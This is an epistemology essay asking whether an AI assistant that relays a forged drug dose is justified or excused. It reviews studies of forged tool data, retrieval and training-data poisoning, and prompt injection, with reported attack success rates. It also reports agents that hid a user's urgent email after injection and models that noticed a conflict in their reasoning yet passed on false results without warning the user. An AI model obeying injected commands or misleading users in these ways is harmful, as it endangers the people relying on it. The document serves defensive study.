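Michael Bergmann uses the first three of Plantinga's conditions to analyse justification and leaves out the one about the environment. Bergmann also requires that the believer not take her belief to be defeated, as Fumerton explains in a review of Bergmann's *Justification Without Awareness* (2006). Reliability depends on how the faculties perform in the environment they are for, wherever the believer is. A demon's victims can therefore have justified beliefs, as long as their faculties were once suited to a world without demons.

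If we extend this account from beliefs to outputs, the assistant's answer is justified because the assistant works properly, the relevant part of its design is aimed at truth, and it would be reliable if the records were genuine. Plantinga can agree that the answer was blameless while denying that it had warrant, so the two theories do not conflict.

Fumerton objects that Bergmann solves only part of the demon problem. If a demon had designed us from the start to form false beliefs from the experiences we now have, those beliefs would be unjustified on Bergmann's theory, and many internalists would still find that wrong. Similarly, suppose the intruder copies the hospital's assistant and sells the copy to another hospital, intending it only to pass on forged figures. According to Plantinga, a thing can acquire a new design plan, as when somebody turns a refrigerator into a food warmer. The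 two assistants could have the same parameters, receive the same text and give the same answer, but only the original's answer would be justified, because the copy's new design doesn't aim at truth.

Extending the theory to outputs also makes it difficult to exclude the label printer. The printer is designed to print accurate labels, works properly, and is reliable when it receives correct data. It also never takes anything to be defeated, so it satisfies that condition trivially. Bergmann's theory avoids this problem because it concerns beliefs, and printers have none. Anyone who drops the belief requirement to include the assistant must either find another way to exclude the printer or accept that a label can be justified.

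### Is forgery part of the design environment?

Plantinga distinguishes a thing's design plan, which covers only the circumstances its designer had in mind, from its "max plan", which covers what it would do in a much wider range of circumstances. In his example, a designer gives a radio a circuit breaker that should trip during a moderate surge of current, but makes no plan for a lightning strike. Lightning would affect the radio somehow, but there is no way the radio is *supposed* to respond. An intruder in a locked database may be a similar case for the assistant. The assistant's 5% success rate on attacked queries belongs to its max plan. Whether its design plan also covers attacks depends on what the developers planned for.

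Developers who build an assistant for the open web surely know that people publish false pages there. They might add a program that compares sources and warns of suspicious ones. If a forgery should trigger that program but doesn't, the assistant is malfunctioning, much as a body is when it fails to produce antibodies against an infection. Or the developers might decide that thorough checking would make the assistant too slow, and accept that some forgeries will get through.

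Plantinga discusses compromises of that second sort. A straight stick looks bent in water, even to someone with perfect eyesight. A visual system that corrected for this might need a larger brain or more energy, so a sensible designer might accept the error. The eye then functions properly in its intended environment, but a belief that the stick is bent has no warrant, because that response contributes to true belief only indirectly, as part of the best overall compromise. Plantinga applies the same reasoning to false testimony. On his theory, therefore, an answer copied from a forgery has no warrant, whether or not the developers anticipated forgeries.

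For Bergmann the difference does matter, because justification depends on reliability in the design environment. If attackers tamper with a fraction *a* of the queries there, the assistant's reliability is

0.95(1 − *a*) + 0.05*a* = 0.95 − 0.9*a*.

This is 94.9% when *a* is 0.1%, 77% when it is 20%, and 50% when it is 50%. Plantinga says there is no precise answer to how reliable a faculty must be, but 50% is surely not enough. Developers who expect many forgeries have designed the assistant for a hostile environment, where it is often wrong. Naive developers who imagine that nobody lies online have designed the same assistant for an environment where it is right 95% of the time. Oddly, its answers could then be justified if the naive developers made it and unjustified if the realistic ones did.

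Plantinga also points out that people learn from experience. After a few deceptions, they stop believing a habitual liar. A web assistant with fixed parameters could rely on the same forger every day until its developers intervene.

### Obligations that come from functions

An account based on what an assistant has actually been useful for gives less weight to its designers' illusions. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that AI systems have obligations because they have functions. We can say that a heart ought to pump blood without attributing a conscience to it. An artefact has a *design function*, which comes from its designer's intentions, and often also an *etiological function*, which comes from a history of success. Knives have the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives cut things, this benefited people, and the benefit helps explain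 why knives still exist. An AI system is trustworthy at a task to the extent that it is strongly disposed to meet the obligations that come from its functions.

When the two kinds of function conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose flawed design leaves it unable to recognise common tumours. It works as designed, but such systems continue to exist because they find tumours, so it is malfunctioning. Similarly, a hospital might say its assistant's function is to report what the records show, and the 400 mg answer did that. But hospitals presumably keep such assistants because nurses get correct doses from them, and the assistant didn't give a correct one.

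Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, denies that a function creates an obligation. He imagines a woman whom a bioengineer created to spend her life navigating vehicles, and who has survived because she navigates well. She isn't obliged to navigate, so it is unclear why a satellite navigation system would be. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that functional items ought to fulfil their functions only when functioning normally in normal conditions. A navigation system that nobody ever installs in a car doesn't violate any obligation by failing to guide anyone.

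The reply makes the obligation more precise but doesn't answer Choi, because his navigator could be healthy, awake and in a working car and still have no obligation to navigate. A better answer is that "ought" has a thinner sense here. The navigator might fall short of the standards for navigators without doing anything that she, as a person, ought not to do. Carter accepts obligations in this thin sense because otherwise we would have to deny either that AI systems have functions or that functions generate norms.

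Choi also argues that a system can be trustworthy because it does more than its function requires. Suppose nobody built the assistant to notice forgeries, but it tends to notice them anyway. That seems to make it more trustworthy, although it had no obligation to notice them. Kelp and Simion compare two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker every week. Parents may prefer that one, but it is no more trustworthy than the other. They suspect that any extra that does make something more trustworthy was part of its obligation all along. This seems right for nurseries, since social norms cover much of what they do. It is harder to see which function would oblige an assistant to catch forgeries if no designer intended it to and no earlier success depended on it.

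Carter's own objection is a dilemma about which functions count. If only representational functions count, such as correctly identifying tumours, many AI systems can't be trustworthy, including AlphaCode, which DeepMind optimised to write useful programs. If all functions count, YouTube's recommendation system is highly trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even when it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that the system may be trustworthy *at keeping people watching*, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member, but this doesn't make it trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories.

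Kelp and Simion also discuss Rune Nyrup, who shares Carter's worry and proposes a different source for an AI system's obligations. Nyrup thinks they come from the norms that should govern the social practices the system takes part in, because it plays a role like a human's. Kelp and Simion reply that factory machines have also replaced people, and it is implausible that moral norms apply to those machines. They think such norms govern how people use a system. In the dosage case, Nyrup's proposal might give the assistant some of a pharmacist's obligations, such as checking an important figure before passing it on. Kelp and Simion's account would do so only if checking were part of how such an assistant normally works.

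### Is sabotage a malfunction?

The assistant passed on a false dose because somebody sabotaged the record. On Simion and Kelp's account, something malfunctions when it doesn't work in the way that would reliably fulfil its function in normal conditions. The assistant did work in that way, since reading the right record and copying it accurately gives nurses correct doses when the records are genuine. So on this account the assistant didn't malfunction, even though it failed to fulfil its function.

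It doesn't follow that the assistant failed to meet an obligation. If a system ought to fulfil its function only in normal conditions, and a forged record isn't a normal condition, the assistant broke no norm and has nothing to be excused for. The uninstalled navigation system likewise breaks no norm, because a system outside a car isn't in normal conditions either. The assistant has a better claim to a favourable verdict than the navigation system, because it also read and copied the record as it should.

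This depends on what makes conditions normal. For the heart, Carter takes them to be the conditions in which pumping blood helped to explain why hearts continue to exist. On that interpretation, a condition isn't normal just because it is frequent. Forgeries might be common on the open web, but if people keep using web assistants because of the answers they give from genuine pages, an attacked query still takes place under abnormal conditions.

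An automated fact-checker is different. People keep it because it can catch forgeries, so forged pages are among its normal conditions. If its detector never runs, it malfunctions. If the detector works as it should but misses an unusually good forgery, the fact-checker fails without malfunctioning, and it can still meet its obligation if it catches forgeries reliably enough overall.

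## When does a system have reason to doubt its input?

In the basic dosage case, nothing in the conversation or the assistant's training counts against the 400 mg figure. Real systems often have more evidence available. The record may look odd, the model may have learned the correct figure in training, or the assistant may be able to query a second database. An assistant that passes on the false figure when such evidence is available has a weaker defence than one that had none. Whether anyone can blame an assistant is a separate question, but we can ask whether a person in its position would have an excuse.

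### Defeaters she has and defeaters she should have had

A pharmacist who reads a notice that the record failed its overnight check has a defeater. Suppose instead that at six in the morning the computer department emailed all staff about the break-in. The hospital expects staff to read such emails before a shift, but the pharmacist did a crossword instead. She has no beliefs about the break-in, so she has no mental state defeater. Many epistemologists would still say that the email undermines her belief, because she would have known about the break-in if she had done what she should. They call this a *normative defeater*. If nobody had detected the break-in, the record would be just as false, but there would have been no email she should have read.

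Egeland's mentalism can't accept normative defeaters, because a pharmacist with an unread warning in her email can have the same mental states as one who never received it. A mentalist can say that her belief is justified but that she is to blame for not reading her email. On theories that accept normative defeaters, the unread warning can make the belief itself unjustified.

The second clause of Goldman's 1979 condition makes a belief unjustified if the believer could have used another reliable process that would have led her not to hold it. Suppose the hospital also connects the assistant to a reliable published drug guide, which gives the maximum as 40 mg. If the assistant had queried the guide, the conflict would have stopped it from reporting 400 mg as the maximum, so the answer fails the clause. If the drug database is the only source connected, the answer passes it.

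This reading makes the clause very demanding, because people could correct most of their false beliefs by looking a little further. Goldman saw this problem and thought a belief could be justified even if gathering new evidence would have overturned it. He meant the clause to cover processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies. On this narrower reading, the clause doesn't require the assistant to query the guide, but may require it to use a figure it learned in training. A duty to consult a second source would then need some other basis, such as a warning sign or the harm a wrong answer could do.

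### When is a check worth its cost?

Suppose intruders have forged one record in 1,000. A cue, such as an edit made at three in the morning, appears on 60% of forged records and 2% of clean ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a record with the cue is a forgery is

P(forged | cue) = (0.001 × 0.6) / (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 0.0006 / 0.02058 ≈ 2.9%.

In whole numbers, 100 out of 100,000 records are forgeries, and 60 of those have the cue. Of the 99,900 clean records, 1,998 also have it. So only 60 of the 2,058 records with the cue are forgeries.

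Suppose that passing on a forged figure causes a loss of 1,000, that a check causes a loss of 5, and that a check always exposes a forgery. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of forgery is above 0.5% (5 divided by 1,000).

| What the assistant has to go on | Chance of forgery | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the general rate of forgery | 0.1% | 1 | 5 |
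| The cue is absent | 0.04% | 0.4 | 5 |
| The cue is present | 2.9% | 29 | 5 |
| A cue is present that is equally common on clean records | 0.1% | 1 | 5 |

Checking is therefore worthwhile only when the cue appears. Over 100,000 queries, one for each record, an assistant that never checks loses 100,000 to forgeries, and one that always checks loses 500,000 to checking. One that checks only when it finds the cue loses 10,290 to checking and 40,000 to the 40 forgeries without the cue, for a total of 50,290. If it relays one of those 40 forgeries, it has still followed the best of the three policies, and a person who did the same would have a good excuse. If it finds the cue and answers without checking, it has skipped a check whose expected benefit was almost six times the loss from checking.

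Even when the cue is present, the record is 97% likely to be genuine. The cue is a good reason to check before answering but only a weak reason to think the figure is false.

The result also depends on the stakes. If passing on a forged figure caused a loss of 20,000, the expected loss without the cue would be about 8, and every record would be worth checking. An overdose could easily be that much worse than having to run a second query. A hospital assistant might therefore need to check every maximum dose, even though each record is almost certainly genuine.

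The last row of the table shows why doubt has to be selective. How much a cue should raise doubt depends on its *likelihood ratio*, the rate of the cue on forged records divided by its rate on clean ones. In the example, it is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1, and finding the cue doesn't change the chance of forgery. With these costs, the ratio has to be slightly above 5 before a check is worthwhile. The same reasoning applies if the cue is the model's own doubt about a record.

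### Nine models and a falsified database

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested how agents respond to a forgery when they have only one source. In their main experiment, they added a non-existent function to the software database that supposedly removed malicious database commands from user input, then asked whether the software was protected against that kind of attack. They ran 30 trials on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in all 269 others.

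The researchers also varied the quality of the forgery, the wording of the question and the sources available.

| Condition | Models | Trials per model | Accepted the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent forgery, yes-or-no question | 9 | 30 | 100% |
| Competent forgery about a software package | 9 | 30 | 100% |
| Crude forgery | 3 | 20 | 0% |
| Better forgery with a visible flaw | 3 | 20 | 15–32% |
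| Competent forgery, open-ended question | 3 | 30 | 3–55% |
| Competent forgery, second source contradicts it | 3 | 10 | 0–25% |

In the crude version, the invented function had a suspicious name that included the word "hack". The next version had a reasonable name but another flaw, such as the wrong file extension. The competent version followed the database's naming conventions and cited a well-known security standard. The agents responded to defeaters (reasons to doubt the text) when these were obvious. The competent version contained no defeaters and the agents had no other source, so their acceptance of it could be excused. Agents that accepted the version with the wrong file extension have a weaker excuse.

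The figure of 100% depends on how the researchers scored the answers. Raters initially classed six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers as mixed, and the researchers counted these as acceptance because each still concluded that the software was protected. Stricter scoring gives the model 80% and leaves the others at 100%. (One of the paper's tables gives Sonnet 100% under scoring that it also calls strict.)

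The wording of the question mattered more. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the software's security instead of a yes-or-no answer, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute the drop to hedging, so it doesn't show that the models detected the forgery. The nurse's question about a maximum dose is closer to the yes-or-no version because it calls for a single definite answer.

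How the data arrived also affected one model. GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim in all 30 trials when the researchers put the data in the user's message, and accepted it in all 30 when a tool returned the same data. A tool result may deserve more trust than pasted text, since the developer chose the tool, but hardly enough to justify a change from 0% to 100% acceptance. In a separate set of 20 trials with pasted text, GPT-5.1 accepted the claim every time if the names of the false entries began with a label marking them as a security test. Such a label is, if anything, a reason for doubt. GPT-5.1's scepticism therefore seems to have had little to do with the quality of the evidence.

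The researchers list other limitations. They tested one production system with one agent framework. In the main experiment, the tool returned the same data whatever the model asked, but they got matching results when they repeated the experiment with a live database. They also had no human comparison group. This matters most for the question of excuse, because if human analysts would have trusted the same entries, it is harder to call the models careless.

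A tool can also mislead a model without any forgery. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its tools worked correctly, but their output left out important facts, such as a cap on the number of results. In one test, models assigned to verify answers accepted incorrect ones 90 times out of 90. When the output included the missing facts, the same models rejected the answers 90 times out of 90. This is the clearest experimental support for an excuse, because the models were evidently able to judge the answers and lacked only the defeater that the missing facts provided.

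### Second sources

To test the effect of a second source, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a tool that searched the software itself and showed that the function didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer accepted the false claim in any trial, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of its eight valid trials. Most often, the models pointed out the conflict and recommended further investigation. The test was small, and the contradiction was unusually clear. When the second source merely failed to mention the claim, as in the experiment with the work logs, the agent explained the omission away.

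This shows that a second source would have led the models not to accept the claim, as Goldman's clause requires. On the broad reading, an agent that has such a tool and doesn't use it has an unjustified belief, assuming it has beliefs. An agent without the tool passes the clause, even if it gives an identical answer. Whether somebody should have supplied the tool is a question about the people who deployed the agent.

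A second source also has to be independent of the first. If the drug guide copies its figures from the hospital's database, it will repeat the 400 mg figure and seem to confirm it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, have built a fact-checking benchmark that keeps a claim and its correct verdict fixed while varying the share of planted documents. It also records which documents come from the same publisher, so researchers can study whether several documents give independent support or only repeat one another.

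A system may accept a false change to a record even when it can see what the record said before. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues falsified the properties of an existing entry and showed three models its contents before and after the change. The models accepted the false version in 96.6–100% of trials, apparently because they took the change for an ordinary update. That assumption is reasonable for software, where an entry should change after somebody fixes a fault. In the dosage case, the equivalent would be a log that shows 40 mg until yesterday and 400 mg today. Honest corrections rarely multiply a maximum dose by ten overnight, so this log would be a stronger reason for doubt than the history the models ignored. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would doubt it.

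### Warnings and general doubt

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried a simpler safeguard, instructing models to verify every tool response independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised. They report no measurable effect, although they give no figures. The models acknowledged the instructions in their reasoning and then accepted the false data.

Yang and colleagues had slightly more success when they told six models to use further tool calls to verify any result that conflicted with what they knew. This cut the rate at which the models adopted false results from 75.4% to 70.0% for web searches and from 40.2% to 30.4% for a program that runs code, and it hardly affected their accuracy when the results were correct. Telling the models instead to compare search results with their prior knowledge cut adoption of false search results further, to 67.6%. However, it also lowered accuracy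 with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%, so the models doubted some correct results too.

In another experiment, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked the model, after it had answered, to review its assessment and consider whether any of the data could be unreliable. They made the same request whether the data was falsified or clean.

| How often the model raised concerns | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
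|---|---|---|---|
| When the data were falsified | 73.3% | 96.7% | 100% |
| When the data were clean | 73.3% | 96.7% | 100% |

The likelihood ratio is 1 for all three models, so their doubts carry no information about whether a record is forged. If one record in 1,000 is a forgery, then one in 1,000 of the records a model doubts is also a forgery. Someone who saw only the results for falsified data might think that Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected forgeries perfectly.

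A more specific question seemed to work better. When the researchers named the suspect entry and asked whether an attacker could have planted it, the three models changed their verdict in 96.7–100% of trials where the data came from a tool. But these figures are for falsified data, and without the rate for clean data they don't show that the models could tell the two apart. The person asking must also already suspect the right entry, and could then just check it.

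A newer model's doubts aren't necessarily more informative. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a paper on coding agents, tested models as reviewers that accepted or rejected correct and wrong items. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, rejected 59.6% of the wrong items and 58.4% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02, so its rejections were almost no evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 23.0% of the wrong items but 7.8% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 2.9, so it caught fewer errors but its rejections were better evidence of one. If it did equally well with forged records, its ratio would still be below the 5 that made a check worthwhile in the example above. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), GPT-6 Astra called its tool results fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6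 Sol, but that high rate is useful only if it drops when the results are genuine.

Prompts may change how readily a model doubts its input more than they improve its ability to tell which input to doubt. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reports tests in which users pressed agents to change their answers. The agents that readily corrected wrong answers also readily abandoned correct ones, and prompt instructions mainly changed how willing the agents were to give in. It suggests that telling valid corrections from mistaken ones will probably require more than prompting, such as a way to verify users' claims.

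Given these results, we can't fault the assistant for failing to express a general doubt that it would have expressed about every other record too. A pharmacist who says "this could be wrong" about every figure is no more careful than one who never says it, and the ward would soon stop listening. The assistant is easier to fault if it had a cue that set this record apart, or if it could have checked the record.

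### When the model already has the right answer

On Goldman's narrower reading, the second clause applies when someone already has the evidence and fails to use it. Yang and colleagues measured something close to this. They first asked each model questions without tools, and counted it as knowing an answer if it was right in at least two of three attempts. They then let it search the web, but replaced the correct answer in the results with a plausible false one. On average, the 14 models gave the false answer to 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly on their own. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rates were 33–40%.

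Some deference to search results is sensible, because what a model learned in training may be out of date. But the rate was above half even for questions whose answers never change. All 14 models answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several then switched to Albert II after seeing the altered results. That switch can't be defended on the grounds that facts change. Because the models had already answered correctly, they needed no second source to avoid the error, which weakens the case for excusing it.

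The models were much better at rejecting answers that made no sense. When the researchers substituted an unrelated answer, adoption across all questions fell from 68.0% to 12.6%. A model might therefore reject a maximum dose of 400 kg but accept one of 400 mg.

Genuine documents can mislead in the same way. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, drawn from medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They gave a document with the old answer to models that knew the current one. Even without an instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently after being instructed to follow the document.

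They then took 50 reversals and changed the question's stated date while keeping the document the same. Changing the date alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. An old date is only a weak defeater, because plenty of old guidance still applies, so missing its significance is partly excusable. The explicit statement was a strong defeater, and the larger models nearly always responded to it.

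Newer models do not always resist planted false documents better than older ones. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five ways of planting such documents and finds all of them less effective against leading models than against cheaper ones. But one method succeeded 52.3% of the time against GPT-4o, 69.3% against GPT-5.2, and 39.7% against GPT-5.5.

Sometimes the context contains the correct evidence as well as the false claim. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose which button to press on a web page. Each page contained a comment from an outsider and records from which a model could work out the correct choice. In the falsified versions, the comment either gave a wrong answer or misstated what the records meant. The true records remained on the page, so a model could check the comment against them.

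Whether it did so depended heavily on a small amount of reasoning. Luna Decisions returns a choice without writing any reasoning first. With an instruction to weigh outside comments cautiously, it chose correctly on 38.54% of the falsified pages. GPT-6 Luna, which uses the same underlying model but wrote an average of about 30 tokens of reasoning, chose correctly on 95.83% and took 1.94 seconds, compared with 0.29 for Luna Decisions. The comparison covers only 48 tasks, but the difference is very large. A pharmacist who could have avoided an error by thinking for two more seconds would have a poor excuse, unless someone had forbidden her to take that time.

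Li and colleagues also tested the cautious instruction on all 1,440 of their tasks with four fast models of this kind. It made all four less likely to accept wrong answers, but three of them more likely to accept wrong accounts of the records. Their explanation is that the instruction led the models to include the false account in their calculations. The models' confidence was not a reliable warning either. On pages with a wrong answer in the comment, one of them, Jev 1.13, was right 37% of the time but had an average confidence of 83%.

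### When the doubt appears in the model's own reasoning

A model is hardest to excuse when it writes down the problem and passes on the false result anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models adopted a false result from the program that runs code. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of these runs and contained the correct value in 64–73%. Yet when the study's 14 models adopted false results from searches or code, only 4.2% of their final answers warned the user, or 1.5% if one model, Muse, is left out.

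The exhausted pharmacist had an excuse because she never took in the notice beside the figure. In these runs, the model is more like a pharmacist who writes "surely 40?" on her notepad and then tells the ward 400. The model had put the defeater in its own context. Whether or not written reasoning accurately reflects what produces a model's answer, the text was available to the model when it wrote the answer, just as the record was. If the record counts as evidence for the assistant, it is hard to see why its own note shouldn't count as evidence against the record.

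Whether a model has reason to doubt its input is less clear when the doubt appears only in its activations. Yang and colleagues trained probes on three models' activations, taken just after a code result arrived, to distinguish correct results from false ones. The probes scored between 0.993 and 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A mentalist who counts dispositional states might say that these models had a defeater, while an access internalist would probably say they didn't, unless the models could also report it. The probes may have detected information that the models never used. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction associated with false results, the models generally adopted fewer false results, but only one of the three became clearly more accurate.

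The probes succeeded because a model can do some of the arithmetic itself and compare its answer with the false result. The assistants that looked up Compound 12 had nothing to compare with the records they found. Their activations would match, so no probe could identify which hospital's record was forged.

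## Does the kind of corruption change the verdict?

So far the intruder has planted a false figure in a drug's record. He could also get the assistant to tell the nurse 400 mg by planting a command in the record, or by planting false texts in the model's training data. The nurse reads the same sentence in all three cases, but the assistant goes wrong in a different way in each.

| What the intruder plants | Why the assistant answers 400 mg | Human parallel |
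|---|---|---|
| A false figure in the record | It accepts the figure | A mistake of fact |
| A command in the record to recommend 400 mg | It carries out the command | Obeying someone without authority |
| False texts in the training data | Its parameters favour 400 mg, and it needs no record | Brainwashing |

The bottom row stretches the term "corrupted input", since nothing false has to reach the model at the time it answers.

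### A mistake of fact

In *On Justifications and Excuses*, Madison illustrates Williamson's account of excuses with an anarchist who paints a perfect imitation of a pedestrian crossing on a road. Someone who crosses there breaks the law against jaywalking, but does exactly what a law-abiding person would do. The pharmacist who trusts the falsified record is in much the same position. In both cases, the person's action would be faultless if the one misleading thing were what it appears to be.

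The assistant that copies the false figure also passes this test. If the record were genuine, the answer would be correct without any change in how the assistant reads or reasons.

However, the pedestrian has clearly broken the law, whereas it is disputed whether a deceived believer has broken any norm. Madison argues that a false belief can be bad to have without being wrong to hold, and that someone who believes what appears true and has no defeaters is not open to criticism. The parallel therefore supports a favourable verdict on the assistant but does not settle whether that verdict should be "justified" or "excused".

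### Obeying someone without authority

Suppose instead that the intruder leaves the 40 mg figure alone but adds a command to the record's notes field for any assistant that reads it to recommend 400 mg, and the assistant complies. The equivalent human case is a pharmacist who finds an unsigned slip of paper in a reference book with an order to tell the ward 400 mg, and follows it.

A statement about the maximum dose gives her a reason to believe it if it comes from a good source. A command, unlike a statement, is neither true nor false. It gives her a reason to act only if the person who issued it has authority over her, and even then it doesn't make 400 mg safe.

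Developers try to build this distinction into their models. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model receives text under labels that mark the text's role, such as a user's message or a tool result, and that each role carries a different degree of authority. Tool results "should inform but not command". Developers intend an assistant to use a figure it finds in a record, but not to follow orders it finds there.

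This suggests that following an injected instruction is a fault in the system's own competence. No rule could have stopped the assistant at South without also stopping the one at North, whose identical record was true. But an assistant can apply the rule "ignore commands in tool results" using only the text and its label, and still report figures from genuine records. So the assistant with the false figure lacked information, while the one that obeyed the command had the information it needed, including the correct dose, and mishandled it. Its error is closer to a misreading than to being deceived.

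One objection is that the assistant may have mistaken the intruder for its user. Ye and colleagues trained probes on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. When text read like a user's message but was labeled as a tool result, the probes mostly classified it as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. If such confusion causes the obedience, it looks like a mistake of fact after all, similar to that of a soldier who has a good excuse for obeying an impostor in a general's uniform.

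But the label on the injected text was correct, so a closer parallel is a soldier who obeys a man wearing a visitor's badge because the man shouts like a sergeant. The soldier has made a mistake of fact, but a competent soldier would have avoided it by looking at the badge. The first soldier might still have some excuse if the imitation was very good.

A stronger objection is that users often want an assistant to follow instructions in a document. Suppose the nurse asks it to prepare the drug by following the steps in the record. She has given the record some of her authority, so the rule against obeying tool results would be too strict. The intruder could forge one step that looks like the others. In another hospital, the pharmacy might have written the same step for a different drug, and the two assistants would receive identical text. Following the forged step would be as excusable as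 believing the forged figure. The argument from competence therefore covers only commands that nobody with authority asked the assistant to follow.

### How often current systems obey

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to make AI agents follow injected instructions. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't measure how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-step attacks.

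In most scenarios, the agent's final response also had to hide what had happened. In one, a user asks for urgent emails, and the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The agent has the correct information and gives the user a misleading account of it, whereas in the case of the false record, the assistant's answer matches its evidence.

Companies report lower rates for some newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside material, but on about 0.05% of attacks where the user tried to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives corresponding failure rates of 0.21% and 0.01% for the newer model.

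It is hard to tell from these results what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an attack either because it recognises where the text came from or because it has seen similar attacks in training. Only the first should carry over to unfamiliar attacks. A pharmacist who ignores slips because they are unsigned is more competent than one who has memorised the wording of ten hoaxes. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to both train and test the model, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that attacker.

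Some of the resistance also comes from outside the model. In Anthropic's tests of its browser assistant, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards on. VentureBeat reports that in a different browser test, safeguards reduced the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. If a safeguard stops an attack that the model would have obeyed, the system performed competently but the model didn't. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, although 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in a more general test.

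These figures support the argument that obeying an injected instruction is a fault in competence. Developers have trained models to obey such instructions less often, without giving them any more information about the particular text they receive. But no training could have helped the assistant at South to recognise its forged record, and competent forgeries deceived all nine models that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested. A good general record does not excuse an occasional failure to resist an injected instruction, just as a careful pharmacist who obeys an unsigned slip only once has still made an avoidable error.

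### Brainwashed or badly taught?

Now suppose the assistant has no database. The intruder published many pages giving the drug's maximum as 400 mg, and the developers trained the assistant on them. The nurse asks for the maximum, and the assistant answers 400 mg from its parameters.

The philosopher Robert Audi stressed that people deceived by a demon have better grounds for their beliefs than people who have been brainwashed. Madison makes a similar point with three people who share a belief. One sees that it is true, another has recently become a brain in a vat and has the same experience, and the third believes it only because of brainwashing. None of them is to blame for the belief, but the first two seem better justified than the third.

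This difference is better explained by how each person's belief depends on evidence. The deceived person believes what her evidence supports, while the brainwashed person would believe the same thing whatever the evidence. Blamelessness can't explain the difference, since all three are blameless. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, reliability in the believer's actual circumstances can't explain it either, because neither the deceived person nor the brainwashed one formed the belief reliably.

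If training on false texts is like brainwashing, the answer the assistant gives after such training is less well supported than the one it copied from a forged record. The forged record put evidence for 400 mg in the assistant's context, but here nothing in the context supports that figure.

But the assistant could instead be like a pharmacist who learned the dose from a forged textbook and has forgotten the book. We would call her deceived, not brainwashed, even though she can't name her source, since most people can't say where they learned most of what they know. Which comparison is better depends partly on how false texts change what a model outputs.

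In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible falsehood, such as Marseille instead of Paris for the capital of France. They then continued training the models on texts about these facts in several styles, including news reports and forum posts, and varied the share of texts that gave the false answer.

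Besides reading the models' answers, they compared the probability of the true answer y⁺ with that of the false answer y⁻, given a question x:

ΔLL = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x).

A positive value means that the model prefers the truth, and a negative value means that it prefers the falsehood.

| Share of the added texts that were false | Share of responses that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
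| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract suggests that more than 55% of answers changed even when only half the texts were false, but its detailed results show a change that large only when at least 90% were false. The texts were also a small set devoted entirely to the tested facts, so the results don't show how much of a model's whole training data an attacker would have to falsify.

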